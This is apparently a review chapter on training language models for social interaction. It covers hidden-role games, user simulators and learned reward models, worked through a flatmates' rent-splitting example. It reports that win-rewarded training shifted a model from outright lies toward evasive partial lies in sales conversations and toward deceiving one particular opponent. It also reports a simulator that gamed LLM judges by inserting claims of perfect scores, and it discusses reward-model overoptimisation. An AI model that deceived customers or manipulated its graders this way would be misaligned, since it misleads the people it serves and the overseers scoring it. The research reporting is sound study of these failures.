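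The drop between updates 180 and 240 came mostly from the hidden roles. In Resistance, a single fail card ruins a mission. The model's spies played one on 98% of their missions after 180 updates but on only 60% after 240, and their wins fell from 52 out of 60 games to 27. A caught chameleon can still win by naming the secret word. After 180 updates, the model correctly guessed "rabbit" in one such case. In the same position after 240, it wrote that it needed to eat some cheese and then guessed "moo", its own earlier clue.

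In the interview with Patel, Sutskever compares current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, becomes one of the best at it, and does worse in a later career than a student who practised for 100. The last 60 updates look like a small example of this, since the model kept improving at the games it practised while getting worse at closely related ones.

### One trained seat or all of them

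He and colleagues compared this setup with two others. In whole-team training, the learning model controlled every seat on its team. In self-play, it controlled both teams and never played with or against Gemma during training.

Within 60 updates, all three training methods raised the win rate in the trained games from 57% to about 68%. Self-play then collapsed near update 90. The model's messages ran on until they hit the length limit, and restarting the training didn't help. Before the collapse, its win rate on held-out games was 42.8%. Whole-team training stayed stable, matched single-seat training on the trained games, and levelled off at about 47% on the held-out games.

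He and colleagues conclude that training one seat also generalises best, but their evidence for this is weaker. They compare whole-team training with the main single-seat run's 54.4%, but the ten lighter single-seat runs averaged about the same as whole-team training. The evidence for stability is stronger, because none of the twelve single-seat runs collapsed. This is likely because the frozen teammates and Gemma kept responding in the same way to ordinary messages, so the model would have lost games if its messages had drifted into gibberish. Lewis and colleagues froze their haggling program's partner for much the same reason.

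### New opponents and familiar teammates

To see whether the model had only learned how Gemma plays, He and colleagues also tested it against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played against. The results below cover all six games. The majority side has to find the hidden players, and the hidden side has to avoid discovery.

| Side and opponent | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, against Gemma | 44.4% | 61.1% |
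| Majority, against Qwen3.8-27B | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden, against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model gained equally against both opponents when it played the majority side. When it played the hidden side, it gained 22 points against Gemma and none against the newcomer, so it had learned to deceive Gemma in particular.

The difference makes sense given how the games work. In Werewolves, one villager is a Seer who learns another player's role each night. After training, Seers announced what they had learned in 63% of their speeches, up from 35%, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. Three or four villagers who vote together outvote two werewolves, regardless of who the werewolves are or what they say, but a werewolf has to say something that its particular listeners will believe.

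But in these tests one model played all the villagers, although it had trained beside frozen imitators. In one game, the Seer said it was suspicious that Kathleen and Laura were pushing for Shirley to be targeted. The other three villagers repeated this almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself in the third person. All four voted for Kathleen, who was a werewolf. Such repetition made up 43% of the model's speeches after 180 updates, compared with 19% after imitation. It is an efficient way for copies of a model to coordinate their votes, but a different player might not join in.

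### Fewer lies and more evasion

The hidden side also changed how it deceived. Between imitation and update 240, the share of its speeches that stated a known falsehood fell from 13% to 7%, while the share that accused a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. An accusation is much harder to disprove than a false claim about an earlier vote, which is easy to check against the record of the game.

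He and colleagues used AI-LieDar to look for the same change outside the games. In this test, an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. Another language model played the person talking to the assistant and judged 290 conversations.

| Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
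| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning replaced falsehoods with partial lies, such as concealing a problem or answering evasively about it. The small changes in truthful answers could be chance. A customer who gets an evasive answer still buys a product with a faulty zip, so someone who counted only falsehoods would wrongly conclude that the games had made the model more honest.

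Here an unwanted habit from the games did appear in an ordinary conversation. A reward for winning strengthens any behavior that helps a player win, and in hidden-role games that includes misleading people without getting caught.

### When a win is too little to learn from

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, are more pessimistic about rewarding only wins. They trained one player in each of six games, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, a relative of Resistance, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and in One Night Werewolf it ended close to where it started. The clearest success was Secret Hitler, whose elections and policy votes leave a record of who supported what. The reward in that game ended at about 0.63.

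They argue that a win depends on too many things, including other players' mistakes. A result from Avalon supports this argument. If the good side completes its missions, the Assassin can still win for the evil side by guessing which player is Merlin, who knows the identities of evil players. When the researchers trained a model on a single role, it improved steadily only as the Assassin. The Assassin's result depends largely on one guess, so a win or loss is a fairly direct measure of whether it read the other players correctly. The trained Assassin said very little during the game and concentrated on the guess.

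Zhang and colleagues then split the skill in two and rewarded each part separately:

- For reading other players, the model had to state which side it thought everyone was on, and the game checked its answers. Accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78% for one model, Qwen2.5-7B.
- For influencing them, the other players in Avalon voted on a proposed team, read the model's message and voted again. The reward depended on whether the final vote went the way the model wanted and how far the votes had shifted towards it. Success rates rose by 11 to 21 points across five models.

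Influencing other players and working out their roles depend on each other, because persuasion hurts the villagers when it gets the wrong person executed. In a separate test without any training, Qwen3-4B won 21% of Werewolf games on the villagers' side. It won only 12% when its prompt told it to plan how to influence the others, but 34% when the prompt also told it to keep track of who was probably a werewolf.

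When the researchers combined both rewards and trained a whole team at once, win rates in nine-player Werewolf rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The trained villagers won 72% to 96% of games against werewolves played by nine other models. The paper gives no win rates for untrained villagers against those models, so it is unclear how much training contributed to these results.

The comparison with win-only training is also confounded, because the win-only runs trained a single player who switched between roles and sides, while the combined runs trained a whole team on one side. He and colleagues' experiment shows that a reward for wins can work, but their model had already learned to play competently by imitation, and it replayed each deal eight times, which makes good and bad decisions easier to tell apart. Neither experiment shows which of these differences mattered.

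The separate rewards require information that a reward for winning doesn't. To reward players for reading others accurately, the software needs everyone's true role. To measure a message's influence, it must have the other players vote with and without the message. In a real negotiation, nobody has a list of who is bluffing, and people who have already given their opinion may stick to it when asked again.

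### Tests of reading minds

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. A standard test is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look. Such questions have correct answers, so a program can compute the reward, and researchers can train a model on them without a game.

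*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) reports that training small models on theory-of-mind tasks did not produce a general skill. According to a summary by He and colleagues of a 2026 version of the work, small models improve on the kind of task they trained on, but the improvement disappears when the task's structure changes. For example, a model can learn that the answer is usually the first place the story mentions without learning to work out what a character believes.

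*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) examines models that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suggests that they do better on theory-of-mind tests because they more reliably apply abilities they already had, not because they have found new ways of reasoning. This hypothesis would explain why narrow training on false-belief questions adds so little. It would also fit the modest gains in held-out games, since a model could call for votes and cite evidence more consistently without having learned anything new about other minds.

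### How similar the new task has to be

Social skill in these models doesn't seem to be a single ability that any game would exercise. He and colleagues took their games from *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 games in five families, and no model is best at all of them. In an earlier draft, *Social Gym and SPARTAN*, Qwen3-32B came first of seven models at Chicken, where each of two players hopes the other will back down, and last at Werewolves.

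Training in one family of social games has limited effects on the others. He and colleagues rated their trained models on 17 of these games with Elo scores, as used in chess. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 42 points, which would raise its expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50% to about 56%. Most of the improvement came from hidden-role games. The smallest and largest models also got better at bargaining, but no model changed significantly in bluffing games, games of alliances, or simple matrix games such as Chicken.

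Negotiation shows the same pattern. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model in each of six two-party settings, including price haggling, bargaining over several issues and scheduling meetings. Training in one setting often helped in another, and it helped most when the two had a similar structure. Among theory-of-mind skills, guessing the other side's next action best predicted a model's negotiation results.

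The researchers then merged the six specialists into one model. It achieved an average utility of 0.627 across the six settings, compared with 0.613 for GPT-5.2, a far larger model. This shows that a small model can become a competent negotiator in settings it has trained on, but it doesn't test transfer, because the merged model had trained on all six.

Practice at multi-issue bargaining would therefore probably help the flatmates more than practice at Werewolves. It still would not include working out what each of them wants, because these settings already provide a way to score a deal.

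There is also much less evidence about people than about other models. The study by He and colleagues had no human players. Zhang and colleagues invited evaluators to rate records of complete Werewolf games without telling them which model had played. Overall ratings rose from 1.43 to 2.52 out of 5 after training, while ratings for human-like play rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which could be due to chance (p = 0.067). The paper describes the evaluators as human but refers to a "scalable evaluator" that may overlap with one of the opponent models, so a language model may have supplied some of the ratings.

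In any case, reading the record of a game is different from playing in it. Self-play raised GPT-3.5's scores in games with people, but in the semi-competitive game, the deals it reached improved only when it played with copies of itself. People also distrusted Cicero, although it kept its word more often than they did. If three players in a live game repeated a fourth's accusation word for word, the others might well vote them out.

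## Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

A program that offers a flatmate 700 euros needs a response to learn from. Rules can't determine that response because it depends on how particular people react, and the program cannot practise on the same two flatmates a hundred thousand times. A user simulator provides responses by playing the part of a person.

The easiest way to simulate a person is to prompt a language model with a persona, such as an impatient customer who wants a refund. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on records of what people wrote or chose, which is a form of behavioural cloning. Some research on redistribution uses virtual players trained this way. The most laborious method is to interview a real person at length, put the transcript in a model's prompt, and have the model answer as that person.

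### Scenes with private goals

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2023) is an environment where language models or people act out social situations. It has 90 scenarios and 40 characters, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked. Each character has an occupation, a personality and a secret. In one scenario, somebody is selling an antique chair for $100. The buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, and neither sees the other's goal. Strangers know nothing about each other's profile, while friends know everything except the secrets.

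The players take turns. They can speak, make a gesture, do something physical, do nothing or leave. The scene ends when somebody leaves or after 20 turns, and a judge then scores each player on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Range | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the player achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character |
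| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | New and important information gained |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the player gave away what it wanted to hide |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | Money and other material gains or losses |

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of human raters on 200 scenes. They found GPT-4 a usable substitute for the raters on some dimensions, especially goals, money and relationships. SOTOPIA can therefore supply both a simulated partner and the score, but when it runs without people, both come from language models.

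### One model in every role

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi et al., 2026) uses SOTOPIA for self-play. In its method, OMAR, a single model plays every character in a conversation. The model writes each character's next message based on the conversation so far and that character's own role and goal. All the characters write at the same time, which is simpler than real turn-taking. At the end, GPT-5 scores each character on the seven dimensions, and the combined score is that character's reward.

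A conversation may contain hundreds of words but brings each character only one reward. Spreading this reward directly over all the words makes the credit for each word very noisy, so OMAR assigns credit in two steps. It first treats each turn t as a single move and gives it the credit

Aₜ = δₜ + γβAₜ₊₁, where δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ.

Vₜ is a learned estimate of the reward still to come as of the last word of turn t. The reward rₜ is zero until the final turn. γ discounts later rewards as before, and β, between 0 and 1, controls how much credit passes back from later turns. If γ is 1 and the estimate rises from 5 to 7 between a character's conciliatory offer and its next turn, δ for the offer is 2. In the second step, OMAR treats Aₜ as a reward that arrives at the last word of the turn and uses the same calculation to divide it among the words. He and colleagues, by contrast, gave every turn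 in a hidden-role game the same credit.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on about 3,200 scenes, then had it hold 100 conversations with the untrained model. The trained model scored moderately higher on the dimensions rewarded in training. It improved more on measures that were not rewarded, especially willingness to compromise. It also did better than a model trained with Sotopia-RL, which rewards individual utterances.

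In one example from this setup, Alex wants fried chicken, while Sam is trying to eat healthily. Alex suggests fried chicken tonight and promises to go to a salad bar with Sam tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues count this as a skilful use of commitment, but the scene ends before tomorrow, so Alex never has to keep the promise and training can't penalise breaking it. GPT-5 judged the conversations in both training and testing, and the trained model's partner in the tests was another model. The results therefore show that the model got better at conversations that GPT-5 rates highly, but not how people would respond to it.

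In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on Werewolf with a reward for winning. When the trained model played the werewolves, their win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves that survived to the end had hidden their identity in 59% of interactions, and those voted out earlier had done so in 35%.

Training was fragile in both settings. A poor message could be rewarded because the conversation happened to end well, and in Werewolf one side wins however badly everyone plays. The models often repeated the game's instructions or mixed languages. To counter this, Jiang and colleagues first had the model imitate good conversations, which for Werewolf came from human experts. During training, GPT-5 checked every turn and cancelled the reward for unnatural ones, and the researchers stopped training when too many turns failed the check. Training failed without these measures,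 so the paper's claim that social intelligence can emerge "without human supervision" needs some qualification.

### A partner who knows too much

One model plays every role in OMAR, but each character sees only its own goal. In many earlier simulations, a single model wrote the whole conversation and was given everyone's goals. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by running SOTOPIA scenes in three modes. In "script" mode, one model was given all the information and wrote both sides. In "agents" mode, each side had its own model, which was given only what its character would know. "Mindreaders" mode also used two models, but each was given the other character's goal and secrets as well.

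With both GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, characters achieved their goals significantly better in script and mindreaders mode than in agents mode. When two strangers had to find a mutual friend, mindreaders did about as well as the script, so access to the other's information explained most of the difference. In haggling, that access wasn't enough, and mindreaders did worse than the script. A scriptwriter can make the buyer accept so that the story ends in agreement, and scripted hagglers always reached a deal. Separate agents tended to walk away when a deal looked unlikely.

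Human raters also found the scripts more natural, which is a reason to train on them. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations, but it improved only a little at playing one character without knowing the other's goal. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle agents mode better. But a flatmate in a script still knows how much the others can afford, so a program trained on the script learns little about how to find out.

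### Predicting particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how well models can predict particular individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey and the games, which showed how consistent each person's responses were.

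A language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study, then predicted each person's answers. The researchers kept the target answers out of its prompt and excluded survey questions that overlapped with the interview. In the table, the error in the games runs from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers that match | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
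| The sample's most common answer, or its average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites a ratio of 85% from an earlier version of a study that based its simulations on interviews. The current version reports 87% for interviews alone and 92% for interviews combined with survey answers. But always guessing the most common answer would score 75%, so these ratios make the simulations look better than they are. The combined simulation closes about two thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency, which is still a large improvement on simulations that use only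 demographic details.

The games are closer to negotiation, since players decide how much to keep, share or entrust to someone else. Here the interviews gave no advantage, and none of these simulations clearly beat the sample average. On average, the simulated players came closer than real people to choosing what would maximise their own earnings. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model on other participants' choices, which lowered the error to 0.24, but this model gave nearly everyone the same answer and tended to be too generous.

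Simulated people are also too alike. When they were built from demographic details alone, the spread of their survey answers was 70% of the real spread, and the combined information raised this to 87%. In five psychological experiments, the effects were typically about eight times as large in simulations built from demographic details as in real people, and still about five times as large with the combined information. Someone using such simulations to choose between two wordings of a rent proposal could greatly overestimate how much the wording matters.

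### Polite customers and real ones

A more direct test is to run the same assistant with simulated and real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from customers of an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people for that role and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

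The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. With most general-purpose simulators it did better, reaching up to 77.8%. The behaviour of GPT-4o as a customer suggests why:

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated customer often begins with a name, email address, order number and order date. A person might just ask for help with a return "under Sarah", so the agent has to find out the rest. When something goes wrong, people call it ridiculous, while simulated customers tend to suggest another way forward.

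Newer models don't necessarily simulate customers better. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 compared with each other. GPT-4o scored 71.2, GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. A likely reason is that developers train these models to be helpful assistants, which are patient and thorough. Prompting may not fix this easily. In a small test, a persona prompt based on the study's findings made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human but lowered its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

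An inflated success rate matters less to a developer who only wants to know which of two assistants is better. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compares simulators with people in 909 conversations on mathematics tutoring and document writing. The best simulators used a profile of the user's background and message style. Their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings, where 1 means the same order. That makes them useful for a first comparison, though they may still misrank two assistants of similar quality.

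To build a simulator that behaves less like an AI assistant, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OdysSim*, trained one on 21.4 million interactions from 62 datasets. Many of the records didn't describe the speaker, so a model wrote a description of the speaker's role, goal and style, using only the first 60% of the turns to avoid giving away the ending. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a separate expert for each of 23 tasks, and trained a single model with 8 billion parameters on the experts' best responses.

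That model averaged 64.6 on the 23 tasks, close to the general-purpose models GPT-5.5 (65.2) and Claude Opus 4.7 (65.5). As a customer in τ-bench, which was not in its training data, it scored 93.2 for its reactions to the agent, compared with 93.5 for people. This is striking for a small model, but the measure compares how often, across all customers, they use emotional or accusing language or change their approach. A simulator could match these rates and still get angry at the wrong moments. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept a small lead on the composite index.

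Training the simulator also produced odd behaviour. In SOTOPIA, where LLM judges scored its conversations, the simulator learned to insert remarks such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. Using a program to detect these remarks and penalising them reduced their rate from 20–25% to almost zero. In tasks where the judge subtracted points for mistakes, the simulator began to write little more than "I'm fine", because a short reply leaves less room for mistakes.

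### Why training is harsher than testing

A simulator used for testing only has to respond realistically to what the assistant already does. But training rewards the assistant for whatever works on the simulator, including behaviour that would fail with people.

In an invented example, a program negotiates for the tenant of the small room, who pays 800 euros. It demands a lower rent once, and if the others refuse, the rent stays the same. The simulated flatmates give in more readily than real ones would, especially to large demands.

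| Reduction demanded | Real flatmates accept | Real average saving | Simulated flatmates accept | Simulated average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 euros | 90% | 45 | 95% | 47.5 |
| 100 euros | 70% | 70 | 85% | 85 |
| 150 euros | 40% | 60 | 75% | 112.5 |
| 200 euros | 10% | 20 | 65% | 130 |

A program that always asks for 100 euros saves 85 on average in the simulation and 70 in reality, so testing only this program would make the simulator look slightly optimistic. But if the program trains with the simulator, it learns to ask for 200 euros because this brings the highest simulated saving. It then saves 130 euros in the simulation and 20 in reality, 50 less than if it had asked for 100.

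A short calculation shows what a simulator would need in order to be safe for training. Let J(π) be the real average result of policy π and Ĵ(π) its result in the simulator. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε, whatever the policy. If π̂ is the policy that does best in the simulator and π* the one that does best in reality, then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε ≥ J(π*) − 2ε.

The trained policy therefore earns at most 2ε less than the best possible policy. But ε is the largest error over every policy that training might try, so we learn little about it by testing one sensible policy. In the table, the error is 15 euros for a demand of 100 and 110 euros for a demand of 200. The haggling program of Lewis and colleagues had the same problem when its imitator accepted demands that people refused.

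Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this effect with people. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, that differed only in the simulator they practised with. One simulator was a language model prompted to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had written in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. LLM judges scored the conversations, here out of 100:

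| Assistant | With the role-playing simulator | With the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 |

In the human study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance, even though training had produced a 20-point gain with that simulator. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

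Suh and colleagues also gave the role-playing simulator personas and real opening messages, which helped, but it remained a worse training partner than the fine-tuned one. Switching to a stronger role-playing model made no significant difference, but a larger fine-tuned model did help, as it learned to predict people's messages more accurately. The results come from one small assistant, and the human study covered only writing tasks, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

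### Harder partners and newer data

One remedy is to train with a mixture of simulators. In the rent example, suppose the program also practises with stubborn flatmates who accept the four demands 80%, 50%, 20% and 5% of the time. If it meets each kind of flatmate equally often, a demand for 150 euros has the highest average saving, 71.25. With real flatmates this demand saves 60, much better than 20 but short of 70. Mixing helps here because the second simulator errs in the opposite direction from the first, whereas adding another overly polite simulator would not correct the error.

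There is some evidence that user simulators can complement each other. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examines 24 models on coding and writing tasks. It distinguishes simulators that do things real users rarely do from those that leave out things real users do. Combining simulators with different strengths matched the range of real users' behaviour more closely than using either simulator alone.

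Consistency training, which teaches a simulator to stick to its persona and earlier statements, addresses a different weakness. A simulated flatmate who says he can't pay more than 850 euros might agree to 900 five messages later just because the program keeps asking. The training could prevent some of these concessions. It doesn't ensure that the simulation is realistic, though, because the simulator might consistently stick to a limit that no real flatmate would have.

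Fresh human data can correct such errors. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes, so that it stays realistic when the assistant behaves in new ways. In the rent example, a few dozen real negotiations would show that people almost always refuse a demand for 200 euros. The program would then switch to 150, where the simulator still overestimates how often people accept. A second round of real negotiations would correct that too, and the program would settle on 100. Each round needs data only on the program's current demand, not on every possible one.

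Suh and colleagues also suggest starting simulated conversations from real ones and continuing them for only a few turns, which gives the simulator less time to drift from human behaviour. For testing, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulators to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard ones. The people whose conversations improve the simulator should not be the ones who test it.

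Collecting new data is harder when the people have a continuing relationship. A volunteer who refuses a demand for 200 euros can close the browser and forget it, but a flatmate who gets the same demand may also refuse the next, more reasonable one.

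## Can a learned objective take the place of a score?

A simulated flatmate, however realistic, gives the program someone to practise with, but training also needs a numerical score for each negotiation. People don't score consistently, since one person's 7 out of 10 is another's 5. They can more easily say which of two negotiations went better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, derives a score from these comparisons.

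### Turning choices into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a response, here the record of a finished negotiation, and produces a number r. Its training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

Suppose the tenant of the small room saves 100 euros in negotiation A and everyone stays friendly, while in B he saves 150 and one flatmate slams the door. Of 100 people, 80 prefer A. If the model currently scores A 0.5 higher than B, it predicts that only 62% will prefer A. During training, each choice of A raises the gap in proportion to 0.38, the probability the model gave to B, and each choice of B lowers it in proportion to 0.62. These changes cancel out at a gap of 1.39, where the model predicts the observed 80%, since σ(1.39) is 0.8. The predictions depend only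 on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them.

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

E[r(y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a response from π, π₀ is the starting policy, and β is the price of departing from it. This is piKL's objective, with the reward model's score in place of the game's payoff and the starting policy as the anchor.

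The penalty is needed because people usually compare responses that the starting policy wrote. The reward model can also score responses that the starting policy would almost never write, but nobody has checked those scores.

### When the score rises and the results get worse

Suppose people often thanked each other in the friendlier negotiations. The reward model may then give points for thanks, and a program trained on its scores may end up thanking the others in every sentence while they lose patience. This is called overoptimisation, because the score keeps rising even though the people whose choices trained the reward model would no longer choose these negotiations.

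Measuring overoptimisation takes true scores for a huge number of responses, which is expensive if people have to supply them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of responses, then optimised a language model against a small reward model while tracking the gold score. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score from the small model.

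If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gains and β determines how quickly the small model's errors reduce them (this β is not the penalty above). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve reaches 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 at d = 2.5, then falls to 0.8 at d = 4 and zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

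Random errors in the small model can't explain the fall alone. If its score were the gold score plus an independent error that varies as much as the gold score does, half of each apparent gain from choosing high-scoring responses would be real, so the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must also contribute. One possibility is that the policy reaches responses unlike any in the comparisons, where the small model is systematically wrong, as with the thanks.

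Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the penalty did not improve the gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Training the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods follow a similar curve.

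### How far more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of the responses is relevant to any one prompt. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, then no training method can gain more on average than

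s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best a policy can do is pick the top response among the relevant ones that were compared, and the highest of N draws from a bell curve grows only about as fast as √(2 log N). Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation.

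To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of truth and trained reward models of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. The peak true gain closely followed a curve in √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the smallest reward model, a curve in log M fit about as well.

If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. Another 40% would take about 63 billion comparisons, so collecting more judgements of the same kind soon stops being worthwhile. But this experiment also used a model in place of people, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

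### Three ways to split the rent

So far the learned score has been an inaccurate copy of the true one, but sometimes there is no true score to copy. Suppose the high earner has the largest room and the flatmates are considering three ways to divide the 2,400 euros. Each wants only to pay less.

| Flatmate | A: equal shares | B: by floor area | C: by income | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earner, large room | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | A, B, C |
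| Tenant of the small room | 800 | 550 | 600 | B, C, A |
| Third flatmate | 800 | 850 | 600 | C, A, B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If three equally large groups of raters have these rankings, each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority, and the majority preferences form a cycle.

No reward model can represent this. For σ to equal two thirds, the two scores must differ by log 2, or about 0.69. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, so A would have to score 2.08 more than itself. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three splits the same score and predicts a 50% preference in every comparison.

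The result is worse if the comparisons are uneven. Suppose nobody compares C with A. The model then scores A 1.39 higher than C and predicts that 80% of people prefer A, when two thirds actually prefer C. A policy trained on these scores will favour equal shares, and neither a larger model nor more comparisons of the same two pairs will correct the error.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this a decisive disadvantage of deriving preferences from scores. According to *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers have observed preference cycles in both human feedback and language models' choices, so the problem isn't confined to constructed examples.

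### A contest between responses

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses comparisons between responses without converting them into a score. A preference model P(y ≻ y′) estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. Two players each submit a response, and each player's payoff is the estimated probability that a person prefers its response to the other's. The payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum, and the minimax theorem applies.

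The rent example can be solved by hand. Suppose one player proposes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. The other player's payoff, compared with an even result of one half, is then:

- for proposing A: (b − c)/6
- for proposing B: (c − a)/6
- for proposing C: (a − b)/6

The mixture is safe only if none of these is above zero, which requires b ≤ c, c ≤ a and a ≤ b. All three probabilities must therefore be one third. A policy that always proposes equal shares loses to income shares two thirds of the time, but no policy has an advantage over the even mixture.

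*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this solution the von Neumann winner and uses self-play to look for it. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a single agent playing against itself is enough, because both players face the same game. In that paper's experiments, the method consistently found the solution when the preferences came from several pooled groups and no single reward function could explain them. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that adding a KL penalty leaves the game with exactly one equilibrium, so separate training runs have the same target.

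Self-play thus regains its guarantee with three flatmates, because the players are now two responses and the flatmates judge them. The guarantee holds only on average, before anyone knows which split will be drawn. Once equal shares are drawn, two of the three flatmates would rather switch to income shares. The game also doesn't account for how much people care. The majority that prefers equal shares to floor area includes the third flatmate, who saves 50 euros, and her preference counts as much as that of the tenant of the small room, who pays 250 euros more.

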